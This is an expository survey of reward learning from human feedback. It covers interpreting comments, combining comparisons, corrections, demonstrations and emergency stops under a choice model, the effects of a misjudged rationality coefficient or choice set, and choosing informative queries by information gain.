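A comparison has a fixed meaning for the training algorithm, but a system has to interpret a comment before it can learn from it. If someone tells a robot to "be careful around that stove", they might want it to slow down, keep its distance or lift its arm. A misreading can be worse than no feedback, because the system learns something the person didn't mean.

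The robot study provides some evidence of how often this happens. In two simulated settings, the researchers tested whether the system could match new sentences to the right direction of change. It succeeded 84.9% of the time in one and 82.9% in the other, compared with 50% for guessing. It got the direction wrong about one time in six, even though the sentences were simple and each dealt with one feature.

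Text2Grad's reward model had more trouble with open-ended answers. It found only 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as bad, and only 46% of the tokens it marked as bad were ones GPT-4o had marked too. Some of these differences may be harmless, since human annotators rarely mark the same words either. Still, each wrong mark pushes the policy in the wrong direction, while a missed one only slows learning.

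Larger language models interpret comments better. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had two models improve flawed replies, with and without feedback on what was wrong. On 1,000 examples from real use, the larger model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without feedback and 89% with it. Feedback raised the smaller model's figure from 26% to 53%, so it still failed in almost half of the cases after being told what the problem was.

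Some of these failures may come from models being unable to act on a comment rather than misreading it. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), a model with access to the correct answers criticized other models' solutions to problems in subjects such as mathematics and science. The other models, which included Claude 3.7, kept making some of the same errors after several rounds. The researchers attributed most of these errors to the models resisting the feedback rather than to poor feedback. Newer models may do better, but the test was easier than real use in one respect, because people's comments are often vaguer than those of a critic that has the correct answers.

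### Letting people check the interpretation

A developer can catch some misreadings by showing people what the system has inferred. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) did this for preferences learned from choices. A language model first proposed ten qualities that might matter in a subject, such as "emotional depth" for films. Participants then made 20 choices between films or between responses to moral dilemmas. One group only made choices. After each choice, the other two groups saw three statements about what they seemed to like or dislike. One of these groups could confirm or remove each statement, and the other could change it on a five-level scale from "prefer to skip" to "love".

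The researchers used these answers to adjust their estimate of each person's preferences, then tested how well the estimate predicted choices they hadn't used to make it. About 450 people took part for each subject.

| Change in prediction accuracy from people's edits | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm or remove | +4.5 percentage points | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Change the level | +2.3 | +2.6 |

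The edits helped most when the system had seen only a few choices. With more choices, it could infer much of the same information without the edits. The list of ten qualities helped more than the edits did. In the group that only made choices, using these qualities instead of ten random directions in the same data raised accuracy by 8.1 points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films.

Participants liked the summaries of their preferences better when the summaries included their edits, even for films in the confirm-or-remove group, where the edits hadn't improved predictions. The two results aren't perfectly comparable, because the researchers tuned the accuracy test afterwards, while participants judged the summaries produced during the experiment. But people who have just corrected a description of themselves will probably recognize their corrections and approve of the summary, even if it doesn't predict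 what they choose next.

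## How can different kinds of answers train one reward model?

Suppose a household robot carries coffee to its owner's desk, and the shortest route crosses a pale rug. The owner might compare two recorded routes, push the robot aside as it heads for the rug, steer it by hand along a better route, or hit the emergency stop. All four answers are evidence about the same preferences, but they take the form of a vote, a change of position, a whole route and a button press, so the developer needs a common way to turn them into scores.

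### Every answer as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of these answers as choices. To use one, a developer has to specify the *choice set*, which is everything the person could have answered, and the *grounding*, which is the behaviour that each possible answer stands for. The chance that the person gives answer c is then:

P(c) = e^(β × r(c)) / Σ e^(β × r(c′))

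Here r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that c stands for, and the sum covers every answer c′ in the choice set. People are more likely to choose better behaviour, and the rationality coefficient β controls how much more likely. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they pick the best option more reliably. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the scores multiplied by β.

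Jeon and colleagues justify the formula by imagining someone who settles for good enough options, which fall short of the best by some amount on average. Many patterns of choice fit that description. The formula gives the most random of them, so it adds no further assumptions about how the person chooses. That is a reason to use it when a developer knows nothing else about the person, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

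In a comparison, the choice set is the two routes on the screen, and each route stands for itself. A demonstration also stands for itself, but the choice set is every route the owner could have steered. A correction is a choice among possible pushes, including no push. The developer takes a push to stand for the planned route, bent smoothly so that it passes through the robot's new position. With an emergency stop, the owner chooses between pressing the button, which stands for staying put from then on, and leaving it alone, which stands for finishing the planned route.

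Suppose the developer has two theories, that the owner wants a clean rug or that the owner wants coffee fast, and considers them equally likely. They give these rewards:

| Behaviour | Reward if the owner wants a clean rug | Reward if the owner wants coffee fast |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the rug | 0 | 2 |
| Clip the corner of the rug | 1 | 1.5 |
| Go around the rug | 2 | 1 |
| Stop at the edge of the rug | 1 | 0 |

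With β = 1, the formula gives the chance of each answer under each theory, and Bayes' rule turns those chances into a new belief:

| Answer | Choice set | Chance if clean rug | Chance if fast coffee | Belief in "clean rug" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison: prefers going around | Cross, go around | 88% | 27% | 77% |
| Correction: pushes the robot around | Cross, clip, go around | 67% | 19% | 78% |
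| Demonstration: steers around | All four | 53% | 17% | 75% |
| Emergency stop at the edge | Cross, stop | 73% | 12% | 86% |

The stop is the strongest evidence here that the owner wants a clean rug. But it doesn't directly show that going around is better than stopping, because going around wasn't one of the options.

In *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, Larian, Belsare and colleagues studied this limit in a grid of six squares by measuring how many reward functions remained possible after each kind of feedback. Comparisons ruled out the most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. A comparison can involve any two routes, while a correction only compares routes with the same starting point, and a stop only compares a route with a shortened version of itself. This ranking compares what whole sets of answers can reveal, so it doesn't contradict the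 table, where a single stop gives the developer more information than a single comparison.

The developer combines answers by multiplying their probabilities, which in training means adding their losses. The comparison favours the clean-rug theory by 3.3 to 1, and the stop favours it by 6.1 to 1. Together they favour it by about 20 to 1, which raises the developer's belief in it to 95%. Each kind of answer can have its own β.

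Multiplying assumes the answers are independent once the preferences are fixed. An owner who wrongly believes the robot's wheels are muddy may push it off the rug, stop it, and vote against the rug in every comparison. The formula would count that one mistake several times.

Jeon and colleagues apply the same approach to words. A robot that never moves would obey "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so. A system can infer this by considering the other instructions the person could have given. The approach also covers a person's choice of which kind of feedback to give. If the owner could have pushed the robot but hit the emergency stop instead, perhaps no small correction would have been enough.

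### How reliable does the developer think people are?

The higher the β the developer assumes, the more each answer changes the estimate. Suppose the owner wants coffee fast but answers carelessly, with a true β of 0.2. This owner will choose going around the rug over crossing it 45% of the time. The chance that they choose going around at least four times in five comparisons is about 13%.

| β that the developer assumes | Belief in "clean rug" after one vote for going around | After four votes for going around and one for crossing |
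|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 57% | 70% |
| 1 | 77% | 95% |
| 5 | 99.3% | More than 99.99% |

All three developers end up favouring the wrong theory. The one who assumes a β of 0.2 is still unsure and can easily change their mind, while the one who assumes a β of 5 is almost certain and has little reason to ask again.

Assuming a β that is too low does less harm than assuming one that is too high. Suppose a careful owner with a true β of 5 wants coffee fast and votes five times for crossing the rug. A developer who assumes a β of 0.2 is 83% sure of the right theory after those five votes. A developer who assumes the correct β would have been almost certain after one, so the low estimate slows learning but doesn't lead to the wrong result.

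*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) proves more general versions of this. If people never make mistakes, the true reward fits their answers as well as any other, whatever β the developer assumes. If someone makes a mistake, the probability of that answer under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise guessing a low β when there is no good estimate.

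Researchers have often set β to 1 for every kind of feedback. This may do little harm with comparisons alone, because the formula multiplies β by the reward, so a reward model can make up for a wrong β by scaling its scores up or down. But it can't use a different scale for each kind of answer. If the owner compares routes well but steers badly, a shared β gives the demonstrations too much weight. Reliability can also vary a lot with the question. In the study of simulated car journeys, comparisons were much more reliable when people also named the feature that mattered most.

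To estimate β, Ghosal and colleagues give people a known goal and see how well their answers fit it. In simulations, they used four such goals with five answers each, then learned an unknown goal from five more answers. When the simulated people made many mistakes, using the estimated β worked much better than assuming a β of 1, and nearly as well as using the true value.

They also simulated people with systematic biases, which no value of β describes exactly. Fitting β helped with people who were short-sighted or paid too much attention to the most intense moments. It didn't help with people who were too optimistic or pessimistic. Even where it helped, it often did much worse than a method that knew the exact bias.

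The value of β also affects which kind of answer is most informative. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations gave more information than comparisons when people were reliable, and less when they were not, even if β was the same for both kinds of answer. The rug example shows a small version of this pattern. At β = 1, the comparison favours the clean-rug theory by 3.3 to 1 and the demonstration by 3.1 to 1. At β = 5, the comparison favours it by 149 to 1 and the demonstration by 159 to 1. Demonstrations are less informative at low β because someone who chooses almost at random has many more useless options in a demonstration than in a well-chosen comparison.

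Seven people then took part in a study, each giving five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned goals. The researchers estimated β from four goals and tested it on the fifth. Estimating β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the system could choose which kind of question to ask. However, the researchers had deliberately made demonstrations difficult by giving people slippery controls, so the study doesn't show how far reliability differs in ordinary use.

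This kind of calibration is also harder outside a grid of coloured squares. A developer could tell an overseer to prefer the shortest correct reply and then count the overseer's mistakes, but the result might not apply when the same overseer judges whether an explanation is clear.

### Which options did the person consider?

A developer can also be wrong about the choice set. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all they notice, even though a cheaper packet with more peanuts is also on sale. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

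The same thing can happen with the rug. Suppose a chair blocks the way around, so the owner can only steer the robot across the rug or over its corner, and chooses the corner. If the developer knows about the chair, their belief in the clean-rug theory rises from 50% to 66% at β = 1. If they think the way around was open, it falls to 44%, because an owner who cared about the rug would probably have gone around it. At β = 5, it rises to 93% in the first case and falls to 8% in the second. A high β makes a mistake about the choice set more harmful, even when the person is as reliable as the developer thinks.

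Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes in simulated grids with patches of lava. A simulated person picked the best demonstration from one set of routes, and the robot learned as if the person had chosen from another. They ran 24 trials for each of five relations between the sets. The median loss of reward was zero in every case, since a small shift in belief often didn't change the robot's best route. The averages varied more:

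| Where the best route was | What the robot assumed | Average loss of reward |
|---|---|---|
| In both sets | Too few options | 0.04 |
| In both sets | Too many options | −0.04 |
| In both sets | Some options missing and some wrongly added | −0.001 |
| Only in the robot's set | All the person's options, plus others | 0.23 |
| Only in the robot's set | Some options missing and some wrongly added | 2.06 |

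The negative figures mean that the mistake happened to help. The large average in the last row comes from a few very bad trials, including one with a loss of 24.7. In the worst cases, the person's choice was the worst of all the options the robot considered, so the robot learned the opposite of the truth. For example, a person choosing between two bad routes took the one with slightly less lava. The robot compared that choice with shorter, cleaner routes that the person didn't have, and concluded that the person liked lava and long journeys.

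Freedman and colleagues suggest that developers should assume a large choice set, because this makes the last case less likely. But this fails in their own peanut example, where the robot's set includes everything the shopper noticed and more, yet the robot still learns the opposite of what the shopper wants. Assuming more options helps only if the person considered most of them.

A person may also rule out options that the developer thinks are obvious. In another simulation, the person only considered routes that ended at the goal, because they thought of a goal as the place to finish. The robot's set of options also included a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The robot treated the person's choice of a long route through some lava as a rejection of the lava-free route, and lost 0.67 in reward.

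Even an emergency stop can be modeled with more than one choice set. Jeon and colleagues assume that the person either presses the button or doesn't. Ghosal and colleagues assume that the person sees the whole planned route and picks the best moment to stop. Their formula therefore treats stopping a robot halfway across a rug as evidence that the owner preferred this to stopping it earlier, but the owner may just have been slow to reach the button.

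The problem could be much larger when people edit text. A user who corrects one false sentence about salt could also have made the reply shorter, friendlier or more detailed. A developer who assumes the user considered every possible edit would conclude that the user rejected all these changes.

Mehta and Losey, in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, assume far less about which alternatives people considered. They train a reward model to score a demonstration or correction higher than slightly altered copies generated by a computer. If someone guides a robot arm along a path, it is reasonable to assume they prefer that path to a shakier version, even if they never thought of a completely different one. But comparing the path only with slightly altered copies can't show whether a completely different path would have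 been better.

### Six kinds of simulated feedback

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments. In six of these, a simulated body learned to move, for example by running, hopping or swimming. One involved a robot arm and three involved driving. No people answered any of the questions. Programs produced the answers from the true reward or from *expert systems* that the researchers had already trained on it:

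| Kind of feedback | How the programs produced it |
|---|---|
| Rating | Gave a stretch of behaviour a score from 1 to 10 according to its total reward |
| Comparison | Preferred the stretch with the higher total reward, and left out near-ties |
| Demonstration | Used the best run by the expert systems |
| Correction | Paired a stretch with a better expert run from the same starting point |
| Description | Grouped similar moments and gave the group's average reward |
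| Descriptive preference | Said which of two such groups had the higher average reward |

The researchers made five datasets for each environment. Each dataset contained 10,000 stretches of up to 50 steps or, for descriptions, 10,000 groups of moments. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback, then trained new systems on the reward models' scores.

The researchers used the Bradley–Terry loss for comparisons, corrections and descriptive preferences. They also used it for demonstrations, treating each one as better than random behaviour. Ratings don't fit the choice formula behind this loss as easily. A 4 and a 7 for the same stretch describe the same behaviour, so the formula would make both scores equally likely. For ratings and descriptions, the researchers instead reduced the squared error between predicted and given scores.

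With error-free feedback, some kinds of feedback produced results that matched the expert systems in three environments. In others, including the swimming task and Ant (a four-legged robot), the results were much worse than with the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally worked best, but demonstrations worked best on the swimming task. In each environment, at least one other kind of feedback did at least as well as comparisons.

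This weakens the case for using comparisons by default, but descriptions had an advantage that helps explain their success. Each one gives almost the true reward for a single kind of moment, whereas a rating or comparison covers up to 50 steps and leaves the system to work out which ones mattered. People would find such descriptions very hard to give, because they would have to put a value on thousands of averaged positions, speeds and movements. Metz and colleagues accept that collecting them would be difficult.

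A reward model's accuracy is only a partial guide to how useful it will be in training. For Ant, the reward model closely matched the true reward, but the trained system did poorly. For a simulated humanoid, the match was weaker, especially with demonstrations, yet the system came close to expert performance.

The researchers then added errors of roughly equal size to each kind of feedback. Reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost the most accuracy, and those trained on descriptions lost less. Reward models trained on demonstrations were less accurate to begin with, but errors affected them less. The trained systems often still performed well even when the reward models got much worse. Moderate errors sometimes improved performance, particularly with corrections, perhaps because they kept the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences. Which tasks were most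 sensitive is less clear, since the paper describes HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, as susceptible to errors in one place and fairly robust in another.

The researchers chose to make the errors equal, but real people may compare two runs well and demonstrate badly. The ranking under noise could change if each kind of feedback had real people's error rate. The datasets are also large, whereas the 2017 experiment with human comparisons used only 700 answers for each robotics task. When Metz and colleagues used less data, comparisons remained relatively effective, while ratings and descriptions became noticeably worse. They warn that the test may have been unfair to ratings and descriptions, because the programs had used the full datasets to set the rating scale and the groups.

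### Does combining them help?

Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of the six kinds of feedback, rather than one model on all six. They then put the models' scores on a common scale and averaged them, and in one version gave less weight to models whose scores were less certain. The combination matched the best single kind of feedback for HalfCheetah, but for a simulated walker it was no better than the average single kind, and sometimes worse.

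An earlier trial, also with a simulated runner, suggests that results depend on which feedback types are combined. Every pair without corrections did better than either type alone. Corrections were the weakest type in that trial, and combinations that included them did less well. Plain averaging gives a poor reward model as much influence as a good one.

Jeon and colleagues found clearer benefits from combining demonstrations and comparisons in simulated grids. After ten questions, the combination left less uncertainty about the reward than demonstrations alone, and the system learned faster than it did from comparisons alone. But the system permanently ruled out any reward that conflicted with an answer, which worked because the simulated people never made mistakes. A single wrong answer from a real person could have ruled out the true reward.

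Mehta and Losey tested their method with real users, who taught a robot arm through demonstrations, corrections and rankings. Users preferred it to other methods, and the arm's movements came closer to what they wanted. This is good evidence that one reward model can learn from all three kinds of answer when people give them, but weaker evidence that people should give all three, because the other methods also combined several kinds of feedback.

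## Which question should be asked next?

A developer who can use many kinds of answer still has to decide which kind to ask for and which outputs to ask about. People can answer only so many questions, so each one should reveal as much as possible about what they want. Researchers measure this information in *bits*. One bit is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers.

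### How much can one answer reveal?

If a query allows N answers, an answer carries at most log₂ N bits:

| Query | Possible answers | Most an answer can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two replies | 2 | 1 bit |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.3 bits |
| Ranking of four replies | 24 | 4.6 bits |
| Slider with 100 positions | 100 | 6.6 bits |
| Ranking of nine replies | 362,880 | 18.5 bits |

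Ranking nine replies gives at most 18.5 bits of information, even though they form 36 pairs, because some comparisons follow from others. If an overseer ranks A above B and B above C, the developer already knows that A ranks above C.

Real answers carry less information than these limits. A predictable answer adds little. If the developer is already 95% sure which of two replies the overseer will prefer, the answer gives only 0.29 bits on average. Mistakes also reduce the information, so a comparison from someone who picks the reply they really prefer 90% of the time can carry at most 0.53 bits. Part of an answer may also be arbitrary. If an overseer has a favourite among four replies and puts the other three in random order, the ranking gives at most 2 bits, although a ranking of four could carry 4.6.

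### Information gain

*Information gain* is the expected fall in uncertainty about what a person wants once they have answered a query. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possibility. Two equally likely theories have an entropy of 1 bit, and a single certain theory has an entropy of 0.

Suppose a developer thinks an overseer is equally likely to want brief explanations or detailed ones. The developer asks the overseer to compare a one-sentence reply about the sea with a paragraph-long one. The overseer will choose the kind they want 90% of the time. Either answer therefore makes the developer 90% sure which kind the overseer wants. The entropy of the developer's belief falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the information gain is 0.53 bits.

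Now suppose the developer asks about two paragraphs that differ by one comma. Both theories predict that each paragraph has a 50% chance of being chosen, so the answer doesn't change the developer's beliefs and the gain is zero. But the answer is as hard to predict as the answer to the other question, so a developer who always asked the question with the least predictable answer would rate the two questions equally.

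Information gain distinguishes them because it equals the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the developer knew what the person wanted:

| The overseer compares | Chance of choosing the first if they want brevity | Chance if they want detail | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty that would remain | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence and a paragraph | 90% | 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
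| Two nearly identical paragraphs | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| A clear paragraph and a garbled one | 90% | 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 |

The last row shows that an easy question can be useless too. Everyone prefers the clear paragraph, so the choice doesn't help the developer decide between the theories.

The gain also depends on what the developer already knows. If the overseer chooses the sentence and the developer repeats the question, the second answer adds only 0.21 bits. Even this figure assumes that mistakes in the two answers are independent.

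### Easy and hard questions

An answer can be hard to predict because the developer doesn't know what the person wants, or because the person can't tell the options apart. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) found that *volume removal*, a popular method of choosing questions for robots to ask, doesn't distinguish between these two cases. The method picks the question whose answer should rule out the largest share of the possible preferences.

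One example is a household robot that could reach for plates at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. Under volume removal, the robot asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 m/s, because a perfect answer would rule out half of the possible speeds. But the user can't see the difference between the two.

To see how much this matters, suppose the user's satisfaction falls by 1 for every metre per second away from their ideal speed, and they answer according to the Bradley–Terry model. The gain then depends on the two speeds and on the user's rationality coefficient, β:

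| Speeds compared | Gain if β is 1 | Gain if β is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 and 5.1 m/s | 0.007 bits | 0.86 bits |
| 2.5 and 7.5 m/s | 0.74 bits | 0.99 bits |
| 1 and 9 m/s | 0.76 bits | 0.99 bits |

When β is 1, a user asked about 4.9 and 5.1 m/s picks the speed closer to their ideal only about 55% of the time. Asking about 2.5 and 7.5 m/s gives about a hundred times as much information. But a developer who wrongly assumed a β of 20 would think the first question was nearly as good as the others. Information gain therefore favours easy questions only if the developer has a roughly accurate model of people's mistakes, a limitation Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge.

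Volume removal provably gives its highest possible score to a question with two identical options. The method works in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring question usually stops at a different one.

In simulations of four robot tasks, users gave an average of 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers, depending on the task, when questions were chosen for information gain. With volume removal, they gave 5.1 to 6.0, and the robots learned more slowly. The researchers then tested both methods on people, 15 in two simulated tasks and 12 with a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour the system had learned from those questions.

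These results show that information gain is better than volume removal, but volume removal is a weak baseline given the proof about identical options. In the simulations, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did. The number of wrong answers is a poor measure of learning speed, though, because random questions can be easy to answer and still reveal nothing.

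The method looks only one question ahead, because finding the best sequence of questions takes too much computation. Under idealized conditions, it still gathers at least 63% of the information that the best sequence of the same length would. If it asks three times as many questions as the best sequence, it gathers at least 95% of the information that sequence would.

Bıyık and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop. The developer sets a threshold for each question and stops when no question's expected gain exceeds its threshold. In the example with the sentence and the paragraph, a threshold of 0.3 bits would justify asking once (for 0.53 bits) but not twice (for another 0.21). The rule is simple, but to set the threshold, the developer has to decide how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth.

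Information about preferences can also be of little use, because information gain counts all uncertainty about them equally, including uncertainty that would never affect what the system does. For example, a robot could learn a lot about which of two routes its owner prefers when a wall blocks both. This is also why the sliders that Wilde and colleagues tested improved the estimate of people's preferences more than they improved the driving.

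### Choosing the kind of question

Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2022), in *INQUIRE*, used information gain to choose the kind of query as well as its content. Their robot can ask for a demonstration, a correction, a comparison of two movements, or a binary verdict on one movement. It chooses a question as follows:

1. The algorithm keeps many guesses about how much the person values each feature of a movement.
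2. It generates random movements that start from the robot's present position.
3. For each kind of query, it lists the questions it could ask about these movements and the possible answers. It then treats each answer as a choice among options, as Jeon and colleagues do, to calculate how likely each guess makes it.
4. It finds the question of each kind with the highest information gain. If the developer has set costs, it divides each gain by the logarithm of the cost, and asks the question with the highest result.
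5. It adds the answer to all the earlier ones and adjusts its guesses to fit them.

The researchers set the cost at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a binary verdict. Because the algorithm divides the information by the logarithm of the cost, a demonstration has to provide only 1.9 times as much information as a binary verdict to be chosen, although its cost is four times as high. This ratio also depends on the unit of cost. If the costs were in minutes and a developer converted them to seconds, 1.2 times as much information would be enough. A change of units could therefore change which question the robot asks, so dividing by the cost itself seems safer.

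The effort levels were only an example, and people may not find demonstrations the most demanding kind of feedback to give. In the earlier experiment by Koppol and colleagues, demonstrations were among the easiest, though the tasks were simple.

When the algorithm ignored how much effort each type of question took to answer, its choices changed as it learned. In one task, it had to estimate eight numbers that described a person's preferences, and demonstrations weren't available. It asked for corrections for the first 14 to 18 questions and then switched to comparisons. This is probably because a correction can point to any of many better options, which helps when the algorithm knows little. Later, it needs to distinguish between a few remaining theories about the person's preferences, and it can choose both options in a comparison to do that.

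In the other three tasks (a control problem, landing a spacecraft and arranging toppings on a pizza), the algorithm asked for one demonstration and then mostly for comparisons. When it also took into account the effort of answering each kind of query, it asked for more binary verdicts. On average, it learned better than systems that used only one kind of query and a system that always asked for three demonstrations before any comparisons. Its advantage was clearest when every query had to start from the same position, because a second demonstration would look much like the first and add little.

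However, the teacher was a program that always gave the best answer it could find. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that people's mistakes differ in their effects. A clumsy demonstration may still show roughly what the person wants, while a mistaken binary verdict indicates the opposite. The algorithm also assumed a β of 20 for every kind of query. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations lose their advantage over comparisons when people are unreliable, so with real people it might be better to start with a different kind of question.

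### When do comparisons beat labels?

In *Active classification with comparison queries*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017) studied whether a program needs fewer questions when it can ask for comparisons as well as labels. The program sorts points into two classes separated by a straight line or, in more dimensions, a flat surface. It can ask for the label of a point or ask which of two points lies farther from the boundary. For a spam filter, the second question might be "Which of these two emails is more clearly spam?"

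Suppose 1,000 points lie on a circle and the line separates just one of them from the rest. With labels alone, the program may have to ask about all 1,000, because the label of an ordinary point doesn't show where the odd one is. Comparisons show which way around the circle the points get closer to the line, so the program can halve the search area each time and find the odd point after about a dozen answers.

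*Bounded Memory Active Learning through Enriched Queries* (2021) shows that when a program can ask for comparisons in two dimensions, answers about five well-chosen points reveal as much about the labels of other points as answers about a whole sample would. In higher dimensions, the guarantee needs further conditions, such as a clear gap between the classes. Kane and colleagues prove that under such conditions the number of questions grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of points, so going from a thousand points to a million only about doubles it. Without them, the number of questions may grow in proportion to the number of points, even with comparisons.

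These guarantees depend on accurate answers to hard questions. In the circle example, the last few comparisons are between neighbouring points that are almost equally far from the line. A person would find them as difficult as choosing between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s.

*Active Learning with Label Comparisons* (Yona, Moran and colleagues, 2022) studies comparisons closer to those in RLHF, in which a person sees one input and says which of two labels suits it better. Suppose a system must learn which of several formats suits each question, from a single word for the simplest to an essay for the most complex. It needs to find the levels of complexity at which the best format changes.

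If the system can't choose its examples, comparisons may not help. Yona and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to k/ε, where k is the number of formats and ε is the error rate the developer will accept. This holds whether the overseer names only the best format for each question or ranks all of them. The most useful examples are close to a change of format, where the best format alone shows which side of the change a question is on. The proof covers inputs that vary along one dimension, such as complexity, and the researchers leave higher dimensions open.

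Comparisons help if the system can choose what to ask. With ten formats, there are nine points where the best format changes. Finding each point to within a thousandth of the range takes about ten well-chosen questions, or about 90 judgements of the best format in total. An overseer who can only compare two formats at a time needs nine comparisons for each judgement, or about 810 in total. But once the system knows the order of the formats, it only has to ask about neighbours, such as a sentence and a paragraph, so each judgement takes one comparison. Yona and colleagues show that the system can learn the order with about two comparisons per format, which adds about 20 comparisons and brings the total to roughly 110.

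So well-chosen comparisons require fewer answers than comparisons used only to find the best label, but not fewer than the roughly 90 needed from an overseer who can name the best label directly. The reason to use comparisons here is that each answer may be easier to give.

### Choosing comparisons for language models

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) applied similar ideas to RLHF at Google DeepMind. For each prompt, a language model writes 16 replies, which form 120 pairs. A reward model with 100 slightly different predictors estimates the chance that a person would prefer one reply in a pair to the other. The system then gets feedback on the pair the predictors disagree about most.

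This rule avoids coin tosses for the same reason that information gain does. If half the predictors give a reply a 90% chance of winning and half give it 10%, they disagree strongly, and the answer will show which group was right. If they all give it 50%, they all rate the question as hard, but they don't disagree, so the system doesn't ask it. In one example, where the task was to classify a comment as positive or negative, the predictors disagreed least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most about the pair "positive" and "Neutral."

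With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the method matched standard RLHF trained on 200,000. The researchers predict that with a million comparisons it would match standard RLHF trained on a billion. That thousandfold reduction comes from extending two fitted curves far beyond the data, so it is much less certain than the measured tenfold reduction.

Choosing questions accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The new method also updated the language model after every 64 answers, whereas standard RLHF collected all its comparisons on replies from the original model. A version that updated just as often but picked two of the 16 replies at random also did much better than standard RLHF, though choosing the pairs improved results further.

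A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger language model, answered the questions in place of people and also judged the final results. The researchers had trained it on real human feedback, which makes the test more realistic than one with an invented formula. But it turned its scores into choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, which the new method also assumes. Real overseers get tired, misread replies and disagree with each other, so the test can't show how much of the saving would remain if people gave the answers.

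Searching through every possible pair can also be slow. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) instead calculate the ideal pair. Its midpoint is the system's best estimate of what the person wants, and the two options differ in the direction where that estimate is least certain. The researchers assume that people struggle to compare options that are very different as well as options that are very similar, so the ideal options are neither too close together nor too far apart.

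When there is only one setting to learn, such as a robot's speed, the researchers' rule of thumb puts each option about one standard deviation from the best guess. If the guess is 5 m/s with a standard deviation of 2, the system offers 3 and 7 m/s as the options. When the standard deviation falls to 0.5, it offers 4.5 and 5.5. The questions therefore get harder only as fast as the system's uncertainty shrinks. In practice, the researchers also adjust the distance for how noisy the answers are.

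A simulated robot can try any speed, but there may be no texts that match the ideal pair. For summaries of Reddit posts, Nadagouda and colleagues therefore looked for the closest match among pairs that a person had already judged. With recorded answers from three people, this method predicted preferences about as well as searching through all the pairs, and it took much less computing time to choose each question. It also did better than random questions in tuning the simulated robot, with a program giving the answers. The study had no live participants, so it didn't test the claim that people struggle to compare very different options.

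### Letting a language model write the questions

The methods so far choose from a set of outputs or calculate a pair to compare. A language model can write a new question in ordinary words. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call this approach *generative active task elicitation*, or GATE. They had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes and then predict their answers to questions it hadn't asked. It used one of three styles:

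- Examples, such as an article title that the person might or might not want to read.
- Yes-or-no questions, such as whether they enjoy articles about health.
- Open-ended questions, such as what hobbies they have and why.

GPT-4 didn't calculate information gain. The researchers simply told it to ask questions that were informative and easy to answer.

The study had 388 participants, 20 to 30 for each method in each of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Some participants wrote a description of their preferences instead of answering questions. In the articles subject, others labelled examples that the researchers chose at random or for variety.

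GATE did better than people's own descriptions in six of ten comparisons by the end, and in seven of ten when the score also rewarded fast learning. Yes-or-no questions beat the descriptions in all three subjects, although the result for stealing bread could be due to chance. For articles, open-ended questions were significantly better than both ways of choosing examples to label. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding.

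Questions can help because people don't always know their own rules. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". An interviewer could have asked about that case. But the groups were small, and the results varied between subjects and styles of question. The five-minute limit makes the comparison fairer than counting questions would, because an open-ended answer takes longer than a yes or no.

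GATE also doesn't check whether the answers to its questions would change the language model's predictions, a weakness that information gain avoids. The model chooses questions based on what seems important. Li and colleagues suggest combining written questions with explicit measures of uncertainty.

### Is it worth choosing questions carefully?

In exploratory tests with simulated users, Li and colleagues found no significant difference between choosing examples at random, choosing the ones the model was least sure about, and choosing a varied set. They cite earlier work that also found little difference between these methods when the examples go into a language model's prompt. These results give some reason to doubt that choosing examples by uncertainty or variety always helps, but they are weak evidence that it never does, because a small test can miss a real difference.

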